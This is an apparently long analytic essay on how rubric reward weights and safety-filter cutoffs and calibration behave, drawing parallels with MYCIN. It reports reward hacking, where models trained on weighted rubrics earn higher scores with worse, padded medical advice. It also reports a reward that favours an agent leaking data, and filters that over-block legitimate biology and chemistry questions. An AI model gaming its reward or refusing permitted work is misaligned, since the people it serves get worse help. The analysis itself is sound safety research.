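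The rubric for this question has seven criteria, worth 5.3 points in total. An answer that meets all of them except the safe dose scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. Two of the other criteria are for giving the formula and writing out the multiplication. An answer that writes out the multiplication has almost certainly given the formula too, so it can get up to 1.7 points for one piece of arithmetic, while the dose is worth 1.0. MYCIN counted overlapping evidence twice in much the same way.

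The researchers also let the judge do the weighing. It read the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. They found the fixed sum gave more control but could be brittle. The importance labels mattered little. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model trained without the labels scored 38.8%, and one trained with them scored 37.2%. The difference may be due to chance, but it fits Dawes's finding that a wide range of weights gives nearly the same ranking.

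### How minor criteria outweigh a critical one

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to one critical criterion, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and a weight of 2 to each of four minor ones. The weights add up to 13.

only the critical criterion missed: (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 13 = 8/13 = 0.62

the critical criterion and one minor one met: (5 + 2) / 13 = 7/13 = 0.54

Training would favour the answer that never mentions the ambulance. The developer could raise the critical criterion's weight to 9, so that an answer meeting only that criterion would score 9/17 and beat an answer meeting all four minor ones, which would score 8/17. But if a colleague later added a fifth minor criterion, the minor weights would total 10, and an answer meeting only the minor criteria would win again. The right weight for the ambulance depends on the other criteria in the list, so modularity fails here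 as it did for MYCIN's rules.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes what this kind of compensation did to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when researchers trained it to give medical advice. They measured coverage by the model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. For appropriateness, they used separate criteria that doctors had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

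| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

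Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to just "My baby has a fever", and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

Changing the weights made no difference, while changing how the same criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more. Part of the problem was good advice buried in a very long answer. If none of the criteria penalises burying advice, reweighting them can't penalise it.

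None of the rewards in the table restored appropriateness to its starting level. But when the researchers trained a model on writing tasks with a weighted sum, appropriateness rose by 16 points. An AI judge scored both measures, so the medical figures are not a direct test of whether patients would be harmed.

### Making a criterion compulsory

One remedy is to give no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Its reward is a weighted sum that drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In the ambulance example, the first answer would score 0 and the second would keep its 0.54.

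A gate like this depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, with independent errors, 23% of answers that meet all five get no reward. Yu's team reduced this risk by using ordinary code to check whatever a model could extract from the answer, such as a time or a position in the image, and leaving only the remaining criteria to a judge. Their full method beat a reward without rubrics by 0.8 to 1.7 points, but it included several other changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

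The gate also counts a criterion as failed if its score is below 0.5, so a small change in one score near that cutoff can eliminate the whole reward, much as a small change in a certainty factor near 0.2 could make MYCIN ignore a conclusion.

### A belief network of criteria

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a softer remedy called GEAR, based on the observation that some criteria only make sense if others hold. For example, an answer shouldn't earn much for its use of evidence if it has the facts wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gave no medical advice.

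GEAR arranges the criteria in a belief network, with an arrow to each criterion from any other that it depends on. A language model draws the arrows once for each rubric, before training, and sorts them into three types. Each type has a retention factor, the share of a criterion's score that survives if the criterion it depends on fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. For a criterion with one arrow pointing to it:

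adjusted score = judge's score × (parent's score + (1 − parent's score) × retention factor)

Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.1 for its facts. A flat sum would count the full 0.9. GEAR reduces it to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.58 if the facts are a weak prerequisite, to 0.25 if they are a strong one, and to 0.09 if they are an all-or-nothing condition. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the sum of the positive weights as before.

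Lv and colleagues trained two models with each kind of reward and averaged their scores on medical conversations, long-form writing and legal cases:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating with the same network | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, then a flat sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. The researchers suspect that it threw away deserved credit whenever the judge made a mistake. The method in the third row is close to Shortliffe's old advice to put dependent evidence in a single rule, and it achieved more than half of GEAR's gain without using any network when computing the reward.

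The retention factors are also hand-set. To test how much they mattered, the researchers raised all three to the same power. Squaring them (to 0.36, 0.04 and 0) lowered the first model's average from 72.6 to 71.6, and taking their square roots (0.77, 0.45 and 0) lowered it to 70.7. The fourth power, which suppresses dependent criteria heavily, lowered it to 68.0, still better than the flat sum. This test couldn't change the factor of 0, and it moved the other two together, so it doesn't show whether 0.6 suits a legal rubric as well as a medical one.

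How the arrows were connected mattered more than the values of the factors. With one shared factor for every arrow, the average was 70.0. When the researchers kept the number of arrows but connected them at random, the average fell to 65.6, below the flat sum. Henrion and colleagues had similarly concluded that in diagnostic networks, the right links were more important than precise probabilities.

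GEAR also removes credit that answers have earned. When the judge accepted both a criterion and the one it depended on, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score on average, and hard gating kept 19%. Discounts multiply when a criterion depends on several others, which probably explains part of the loss. On a smaller set of cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65%.

The benchmarks are not mainly about safety, although the medical one includes safety criteria. The main results are rubric scores, the kind of measure that improved in the medical experiment while the answers got worse. People also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one, and they preferred GEAR's in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. That is reassuring, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the advice was correct.

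### Weights for an agent's safety

An AI agent can send messages, move money or delete files through software tools, so a safe final answer isn't enough. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score the whole sequence of actions on four dimensions: which tools the agent used, what it passed to them (the arguments), what it told the user, and whether it was helpful. Each dimension gets a score from −1 to 1. The reward is their weighted average, and the weights depend on the kind of task:

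| Dimension | Harmful task | Sensitive task | Benign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A sensitive task is a legitimate request where a mistake could do harm. Suppose one agent completes such a task but passes private data to a tool, failing the argument dimension completely. Another agent stays safe but doesn't do the job:

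unsafe arguments, task done: (2.5 − 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5 = 0.53

safe, task not done: (2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5) / 8.5 = 0.41

On these figures, the agent that leaked the data gets the higher reward. RUBAS can mark a criterion as strict, so that breaking it penalizes the whole dimension, but the dimensions are still added together, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Helpfulness has no weight on harmful tasks, so it can't offset a low score there.

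The training worked fairly well. On Qwen3-8B, an average of four measures of unsafe behaviour fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a reward based on simple rules. Accuracy at using tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The improvement was much smaller on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the average fell from 37.1% to 28.2%.

Loye and colleagues chose their fixed weights after comparing them with weights that a language model wrote for each task. The fixed weights did better on safety by 0.1 to 3.0 points, and the two sets were within a point of each other on tool use. This is evidence that the fixed weights were no worse than the model-written ones, but it doesn't show that 2.5 was better than 2 or 3. The comparison also used the same benchmarks as the main results, which could slightly exaggerate how well the chosen weights did.

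Removing a whole dimension had larger effects. The safety score fell by 12 points without the response dimension. Removing the argument dimension, which checks what the agent passes to its tools, raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy at using tools by 3.8. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have deleted that check.

### A cutoff at Meta and fitted weights at OpenAI

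Developers set numbers like these before rubric rewards became common. For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained separate reward models to score safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

For a prompt without the tag, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 therefore kept 0.14 as its reward, while an answer at 0.16 might have received 0.9 for being helpful. Meta rescaled the result before training, but the jump remained. The cutoff resembles MYCIN's 0.2, except that Meta measured how well its own worked, and nobody had comparable figures for MYCIN's. On a test set, 89% of the answers that Meta's cutoff flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones.

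OpenAI estimated its weights from examples. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke the behaviour they wanted into short statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or that it contains judgmental language. A grading model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The reward was an ordinary helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of about twenty of these probabilities.

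To find the weights, the researchers generated sets of answers whose proper order they knew. If the model should refuse a request, a short and polite refusal ranked first, judgmental or illogical refusals came next, and an answer with the forbidden content came last. They fitted the weights so that the total reward, including the helpfulness score, put the answers in that order. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a version trained on human feedback.

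People still supplied the values, but as rankings, which are easier to give and to argue about than a weight of 0.7. Fitting the weights also took account of how they would interact with the helpfulness score, which a person choosing them one at a time would probably miss. But fitting couldn't change the form of the reward. In the tuning study of the 1980s, even the best possible numbers couldn't make up for a formula that couldn't express how two findings interacted.

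*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the later method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The method penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and also rewards helpfulness. Grading harm by severity makes sense, but someone still has to decide how much worse one harm is than another.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

The judge can also change how much influence a weight has. Some systems use a continuous score for how strongly the judge favours "yes", rather than a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between a criterion's average score when answers met it and when they didn't. If the gap is 30 for one criterion and 10 for another, the first has three times the influence even when their weights are equal. With one judge model, the gaps averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

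The natural correction is to rescale every criterion to the same gap. When Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. The imbalance had also helped by accident, since it gave less influence to some of the criteria that the judge scored inaccurately. Similarly, Wise's correction to MYCIN's serial formula made some of its answers worse.

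Judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *RAR²* (2026), researchers asked a judge the same question about the same answer several times. On HealthBench, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. The researchers then kept a criterion only if they were confident enough that the real differences between answers were at least as large as the judge's remaining noise. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 46.2% to 49.7%. The required level of confidence is another threshold, and the filter could remove a vital criterion just because it is hard to judge, so the method lets developers protect criteria from removal.

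### A value instead of a belief

Adams's and Johnson's proofs against certainty factors don't apply to reward weights, because they concern the rules of probability and a reward weight is closer to a utility. A developer who gives a critical criterion a weight of 5 and each minor one a weight of 2 has decided that three minor criteria together are worth more than the critical one, which may be a terrible decision but is a coherent one.

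Hand-set reward weights do share with certainty factors the assumption that each number can be set independently of the others. A sum expresses the developer's values correctly only if each criterion is worth the same amount whatever happens to the others. A reminder to drink water is useful in an answer that sends a patient to hospital, but in an answer that should have done so and didn't, it may make things worse by suggesting that home care is enough. No single weight for the reminder is right in both answers, just as no single certainty factor was right for clouds in both summer and winter.

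GEAR separates belief from value better than MYCIN did. The judge's scores estimate whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weights record how much that matters. But the retention factors mix the two again, because GEAR applies them to the probability that a criterion holds. An answer with the wrong facts may still cite its sources perfectly, and the errors reduce only what those citations are worth. With a single arrow, the reward is the same whether the factor lowers the probability or the value. In a chain, the reduced probability also weakens the criteria further along, as if the judge had scored the citations as less likely to be there.

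### What optimisation adds

MYCIN's arithmetic had no effect on the bacteria, so the 0.6 that Rule 36 gave for a rod shape could not change an organism's shape. A model in training does change in response to its score, and it can raise that score either by improving its answers or by finding answers that the formula overrates. Yu and colleagues, who designed the gate for image questions, point out that a scoring error only adds noise when the answers are fixed, but becomes an incentive once a model trains on it.

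Some criteria are also easier to learn than others. In the ambulance example, suppose a certain amount of training could raise the chance of meeting the critical criterion from 20% to 30%, or the chance of meeting one minor criterion from 20% to 90%. The first adds 0.1 × 5/13 = 0.04 to the average reward, and the second adds 0.7 × 2/13 = 0.11. The minor criterion adds more even though its weight is less than half as large. To correct for this, the developer would have to raise the critical criterion's weight, which would then reflect difficulty as well as importance. Victor Yu's certainty factors had the same problem after he fitted them to MYCIN's cutoff.

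Developers can look for such incentives before training. In the medical experiment, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming one more item from the checklist without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, so an answer could do both and still score much higher. Suggesting a needless high-risk test did not lower the score. A harmless paraphrase moved the score by about a point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test were no larger than noise.

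The model quickly learned to exploit this. When the researchers repeated the medical training and tested the model at intervals, its appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that this restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning.

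This weakens the case for rough weights, because Dawes's results came from people whose qualities did not change in response to the formula. A rubric may rank a model's early answers well because answers that mention more relevant items also tend to be better. After training, the model may mention the items without the reasoning that used to accompany them. In the experiments above, changing the weights still mattered less than changing the criteria or how they were combined, but those tests compared only a few sets of weights on fairly small models.

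Developers sometimes anticipate a shortcut and block it. Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 from the reward if the agent leaves its reasoning blank, because it might otherwise skip the reasoning to avoid breaking a safety rule. A shortcut that nobody has anticipated is harder to spot, since the reward goes up. In the medical experiment, a developer who checked only coverage would have seen it improve by more than five points. The researchers found the drop in appropriateness only because they had kept some of the doctors' criteria out of training.

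## Confidence scores and cutoffs in safety filters

Besides training a model, developers usually run a filter that checks its inputs and outputs. The filter scores each piece of text and compares the score with a threshold, much as MYCIN compared a certainty factor (CF) with 0.2. The score may come from a guard model, which classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, or from a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job.

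Suppose someone writes that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. The filter puts the message in a fixed prompt and has a language model answer "A" to flag it or "B" to leave it alone. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If it gives "A" 0.72 and "B" 0.18, the filter ignores all other tokens and rescales these two to add up to 1, so the score for flagging is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. A filter with one cutoff at 0.5 would block the message. A filter with cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.95 would allow messages that score below 0.3, block those above 0.95, and send those in between, including this one, to a person.

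The message is harmless, but *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports that two general-purpose models flagged a very similar one in a test.

The 0.8 in this example is a token probability. It measures how likely the model is to write "A" after that instruction, which may differ from how likely the text is to be harmful. Some classifiers instead compute a score in an extra output layer trained on labelled examples. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence from 1 to 10, which works even when the company running the model hides the token probabilities. Hu found that stated confidence matched actual accuracy better than token probability did for all six general-purpose models tested. But token probability was better at singling out the answers most likely to be wrong, probably in part because a ten-point scale gives many items the same score.

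### Opposite mistakes on the same items

Hu combined seven public safety benchmarks into one test with about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. The items include dangerous requests, offensive dialogue, immoral actions, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The balance matters because a model that flags everything would score well on a test with only harmful items.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
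|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

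Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo let through 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The guard models mostly flagged fewer harmless items, but two of them missed a third or more of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed fell outside that policy. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with two of the benchmarks. Hu also left the moral-judgement benchmark out of the guards' figures. These are all fairly small open models, but a newer commercial one, GPT-5.4-mini, still missed 19% of the harmful items.

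Some of these rates depended on which letter stood for which answer. When Hu swapped the letters so that (A) meant leaving the text alone, OLMo's false-alarm rate on the moral-judgement items rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. In 4 of 12 comparisons, the swap reversed which type of error was more common. MYCIN's answers could likewise depend on how someone had written a rule.

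The mix of false alarms and misses depends on the cutoff as well as the model, so Hu's conclusion that the choice of model sets the mix is a little too strong. In the test, each model picked the letter it assigned the higher probability, which amounts to a cutoff of 0.5. Raising Llama's cutoff would produce fewer false alarms and more misses. How many misses it would add for each false alarm removed depends on how well the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones.

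### Scores that are too confident

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, researchers group a model's decisions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose a filter makes 60 decisions at a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 right, then makes 40 at 0.70 and gets 28 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

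A filter can have a low calibration error and still be bad at detecting harmful content. If half the examples in a test were harmful, a model that always answered with 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless. OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error of the six general-purpose models but by far the highest miss rate.

All six models were overconfident. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, the temperature. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with OLMo's temperature and 0.62 with Llama's.

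Temperature scaling changed no decisions, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 and the items stay in the same order. But it also cannot correct a tendency to flag too much. Llama's confidence had an error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. After scaling, Llama still had the highest calibration error of the six.

A cutoff also does not carry over from one model to another, because the models' temperatures differ. On a test where half the items are harmful, a raw score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 69% for OLMo and 56% for Llama. A developer who replaced one model with the other but kept the 0.9 cutoff would have a different filter. Yu's CFs for MYCIN's meningitis rules were likewise tied to one cutoff.

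Guard models make confident mistakes too. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to several guards a little at a time and tracked the score. In one example, the guards' scores depended heavily on the phrase "credit card details", and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict. They also found very high confidence when a suspicious phrase turned out to be irrelevant.

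The training method makes a large difference. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model to judge whether prompts were safe. These are the averages over the three sizes on OpenAI's moderation test set:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.193 |
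| Supervised, on the correct labels | 86.5% | 0.042 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning before the verdict | 88.5% | 0.113 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most accurate moderators, but their confidence stayed close to 1 almost regardless of the item. A model that always gave a confidence of 1 and was right 88.5% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.115, almost exactly the figure in the table. Yaldiz and colleagues explain that the final word only restates a verdict the model has already reached. Once the written reasoning ends in "unsafe", the same word is nearly certain to follow as the verdict, even if the reasoning was poor. They then changed the training to adjust the probability of that final word directly, which cut calibration error by up to 0.09 with about the same accuracy.

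### What 0.9 means when harm is rare

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead, because calibration depends on how common harmful items were in the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, and 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones score about 0.9. A score of 0.9 is well calibrated on this test, since 90 of those 100 items are harmful.

Now use the same filter on 10,000 real messages, of which 1% are harmful. If messages of each kind score as they did in the test, 9 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones will score about 0.9. Only 9 of those 108 messages are harmful, or 8%. The odds give the same answer. On a balanced test the prior odds are 1, so a score of 0.9 means a likelihood ratio of 9:

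posterior odds = 1/99 × 9 = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083

| Calibrated score on a half-harmful test | Likelihood ratio | If 10% of messages are harmful | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A developer who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm in real traffic repeats the old confusion between a change in belief and a degree of belief. The guard model built by Lek and colleagues illustrates the distinction. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, then takes the difference between the logarithms, which is Peirce's weight of evidence. To turn this into a probability, the researchers explicitly assume that safe and unsafe text are equally common. An ordinary classifier trained on balanced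 data has a similar but unstated assumption built into its score.

The correction is easy if the developer knows what share of the traffic is harmful, but developers often have to guess. The correction also assumes that real messages resemble the test items. Benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while most real messages are bland and may rarely score 0.9. In that case, a score of 0.9 would be stronger evidence of harm than the test suggested, and the 8% estimate would be too low.

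### One cutoff, different subjects

The share of harmful messages varies by subject, and so does a filter's ability to recognise harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's filters for blocking information about chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. They blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of those the model itself refused. The false-alarm rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a harder, graduate-level set.

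A student of advanced chemistry would therefore have been wrongly blocked far more often than most users, although the thresholds were the same. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the classifier's limited understanding of technical material. Their explanation is supported by the fact that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions while catching the same share of attacks.

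Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that by 2026 the company had reduced refusals on harmless queries to 0.05% in a month of real traffic for one model. But a filter with a low average can still block nearly everything in one subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the biology filter to block almost all questions in the subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test with 15 exam questions per subject, found no blocks in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The filter blocked 9 of the 15 college chemistry questions and all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked only 11 of the 15 virology questions, although virology is much closer to the danger the filter is meant to prevent.

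Larger tests show a similar pattern. The evaluation company Vals AI reported in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that refusals were especially common on biology and cybersecurity questions. It let a weaker model answer the questions Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting the refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its GPQA score from 93.18% to 55.56%.

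In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that define the biology filter's task and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions. The announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change reduced protection, or by how much. Switching in the next version is still very uneven. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports switches on 23 of 267 tasks in one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, and on 195 of 262 in another, SRE Bench. Not all of these are false alarms by Anthropic's standard, since it deliberately restricts some legitimate work that could also help an attacker.

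### Setting a cutoff from data

A developer with labelled examples can set a cutoff to meet a target error rate, rather than finding one by trial and error as MYCIN's builders did. To flag only 0.5% of harmless messages, for instance, the developer can score 10,000 of them and place the cutoff just below the 50th highest score. Because of sampling error, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.36% to 0.64%.

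Sharma and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for prompts and one for answers, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms. The rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations, reach at most 5% on single questions, and rise by at most 5 points on a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They set the thresholds again for an improved system. People still chose the 0.5 and the 5, but these numbers have a definite meaning, and anyone with the data can check whether the filter meets them. The limits apply only to the messages measured, which is how a system that met all three could block 26% of graduate chemistry questions.

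Some systems set cutoffs from the distribution of scores. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial filter that reviews cases flagged by an earlier model. It has one cutoff for confirming a case automatically and another for releasing it, each based on the scores of its own class. Uncertain cases stay under the original controls. A percentile cutoff determines how many items pass it, but doesn't by itself determine how many of those decisions are right.

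A second approach uses Elkan's formula from the MYCIN case to set the cutoff from explicit judgements of how bad a miss and a false alarm are. The formula needs probabilities that are correct for real traffic, so the balanced-test score has to be converted first. A cutoff on the unconverted score depends on an unstated judgement of how bad each error is. If 1% of messages are harmful, a cutoff of 0.5 on the balanced scale blocks any message with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, which is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If 0.1% are harmful, the same cutoff is right only if a miss is 999 times as bad.

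Such a ratio may be reasonable. Anthropic justified its broad biology filter by saying that misuse could be catastrophic, though it gave no figure. The danger is that a developer who accepts a default cutoff chooses a ratio without knowing it.

The best model also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. When the two count equally and at most 5% of items are harmful, OLMo comes out best in Hu's calculation, although it missed more than half of the harmful items. But when 1% of items are harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would do better than OLMo under the same weighting. Given Hu's error rates, OLMo is worth using at that 1% level only if a miss is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

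The right cutoff also depends on what the system does with the exchanges it flags. In Anthropic's newer system, a first check that uses little compute sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so its cutoff can allow more false alarms.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a cutoff that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates the original method and extends it. To limit misses, a developer collects n harmful examples and picks the least strict cutoff that satisfies:

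(number of examples missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The extra 1 counts the next, unseen item as a miss. With 999 examples and a target of 5%, the cutoff can miss at most 49 of them. The next harmful item then has at most a 5% chance of getting through. With fewer than 19 examples, no cutoff satisfies the condition, so the filter has to flag everything.

This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores require a stricter cutoff, which causes more false alarms. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the examples and the new item were equally likely to arrive in any order. The 5% is an average, both over the sets of examples the developer might have drawn and over all kinds of harm. An unusually easy set could lead to a true miss rate of 6%, and a filter could meet the target overall while missing 30% of one rare category.

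Angelopoulos also covers filters that send uncertain items to a person. The developer wants to limit the error rate among the items the filter decides itself. A stricter confidence threshold usually lowers this rate, but can raise it if the filter was right about most of the extra items it now sends to the person. The guarantee therefore includes an allowance for how far the chosen threshold would move if one example were missing. Angelopoulos expects the allowance to be small when the filter's wrong decisions tend to get lower confidence scores than its right ones.

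In Hu's results, the quality of that ranking varies between models. When people took over the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. Temperature scaling would not help OLMo, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

### When the messages change

The chance that a flagged message is harmful depends on how common harmful messages are. A change in how common they are does not by itself affect the filter's miss rate, which is a share of harmful messages, or its false-alarm rate, which is a share of harmless ones. If harmful messages became ten times rarer, the probability that a message scoring 0.9 is harmful would fall from 8.3% to 0.9%, and a cutoff chosen by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms would have to change.

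A change in the messages is worse, because new slang, another language or a new type of harm can alter both rates. It also breaks exchangeability, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a known repair, which trains a program to tell old messages from new ones and uses its results to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. For three of the four safety classifiers, the program separated the two groups so perfectly that every old example got the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore did nothing, and the program gave no warning of this.

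Coverage is how often the method's set of possible labels includes the right one. For one type of shift, simplifying the data before the comparison raised coverage by 33 percentage points with Llama Guard and by 20.5 with ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure whether simplifying the data would restore coverage for the other types.

A developer can at least watch for changes in the scores. Leong's monitor compared the latest scores with an earlier sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. It detected 87% of the shifts, after about 40 messages on average, and raised no false alarms on a matching stream that had not shifted. But these shifts were unusually obvious, because the earlier sample was harmless and the shifted streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts. The alarm also has its own threshold, and on varied production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times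 as frequent unless Leong reset that threshold using representative messages.

Three reasoning models gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts because their replies were limited to 16 tokens, which they used up on hidden reasoning. If the software reads an empty reply as a default score, it treats an unscored prompt as if the model had scored it.

### Testing the scores against outcomes

Nobody ran a test like Hu's on most of MYCIN's certainty factors. For example, nobody checked whether the evidence for Rule 36 was 2.5 times as common in patients with bacteroides as in those without. A filter's developer can find out within hours that a score of 0.9 is right only 70% of the time, then fit a correction and test it on new items. This is an advance over certainty factors even if the score has no sound derivation.

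The test is only as reliable as its labels, which record someone's judgement under a particular policy. Hu had two AI models relabel 150 items. Their overall agreement with the original labels was high, at 0.89 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the Aegis benchmark it was only 0.68 and 0.61, so some of the apparent errors there may be disagreements about the policy.

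Misses are also much harder to count than false alarms once a filter is in use. People complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, but a harmful message that gets through may leave no trace. To find the misses, someone has to label a random sample of what the filter allowed. If 1% of messages are harmful and the filter misses a tenth of them, 10,000 labels will turn up about ten misses. If only one message in a million is harmful, finding a single miss at the same miss rate would take about ten million labels. For the rarest and worst harms, developers therefore have to measure misses on attacks they have written or collected themselves, and the resulting rate applies only to those attacks.

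## Combining several safeguards and judging a whole safety argument

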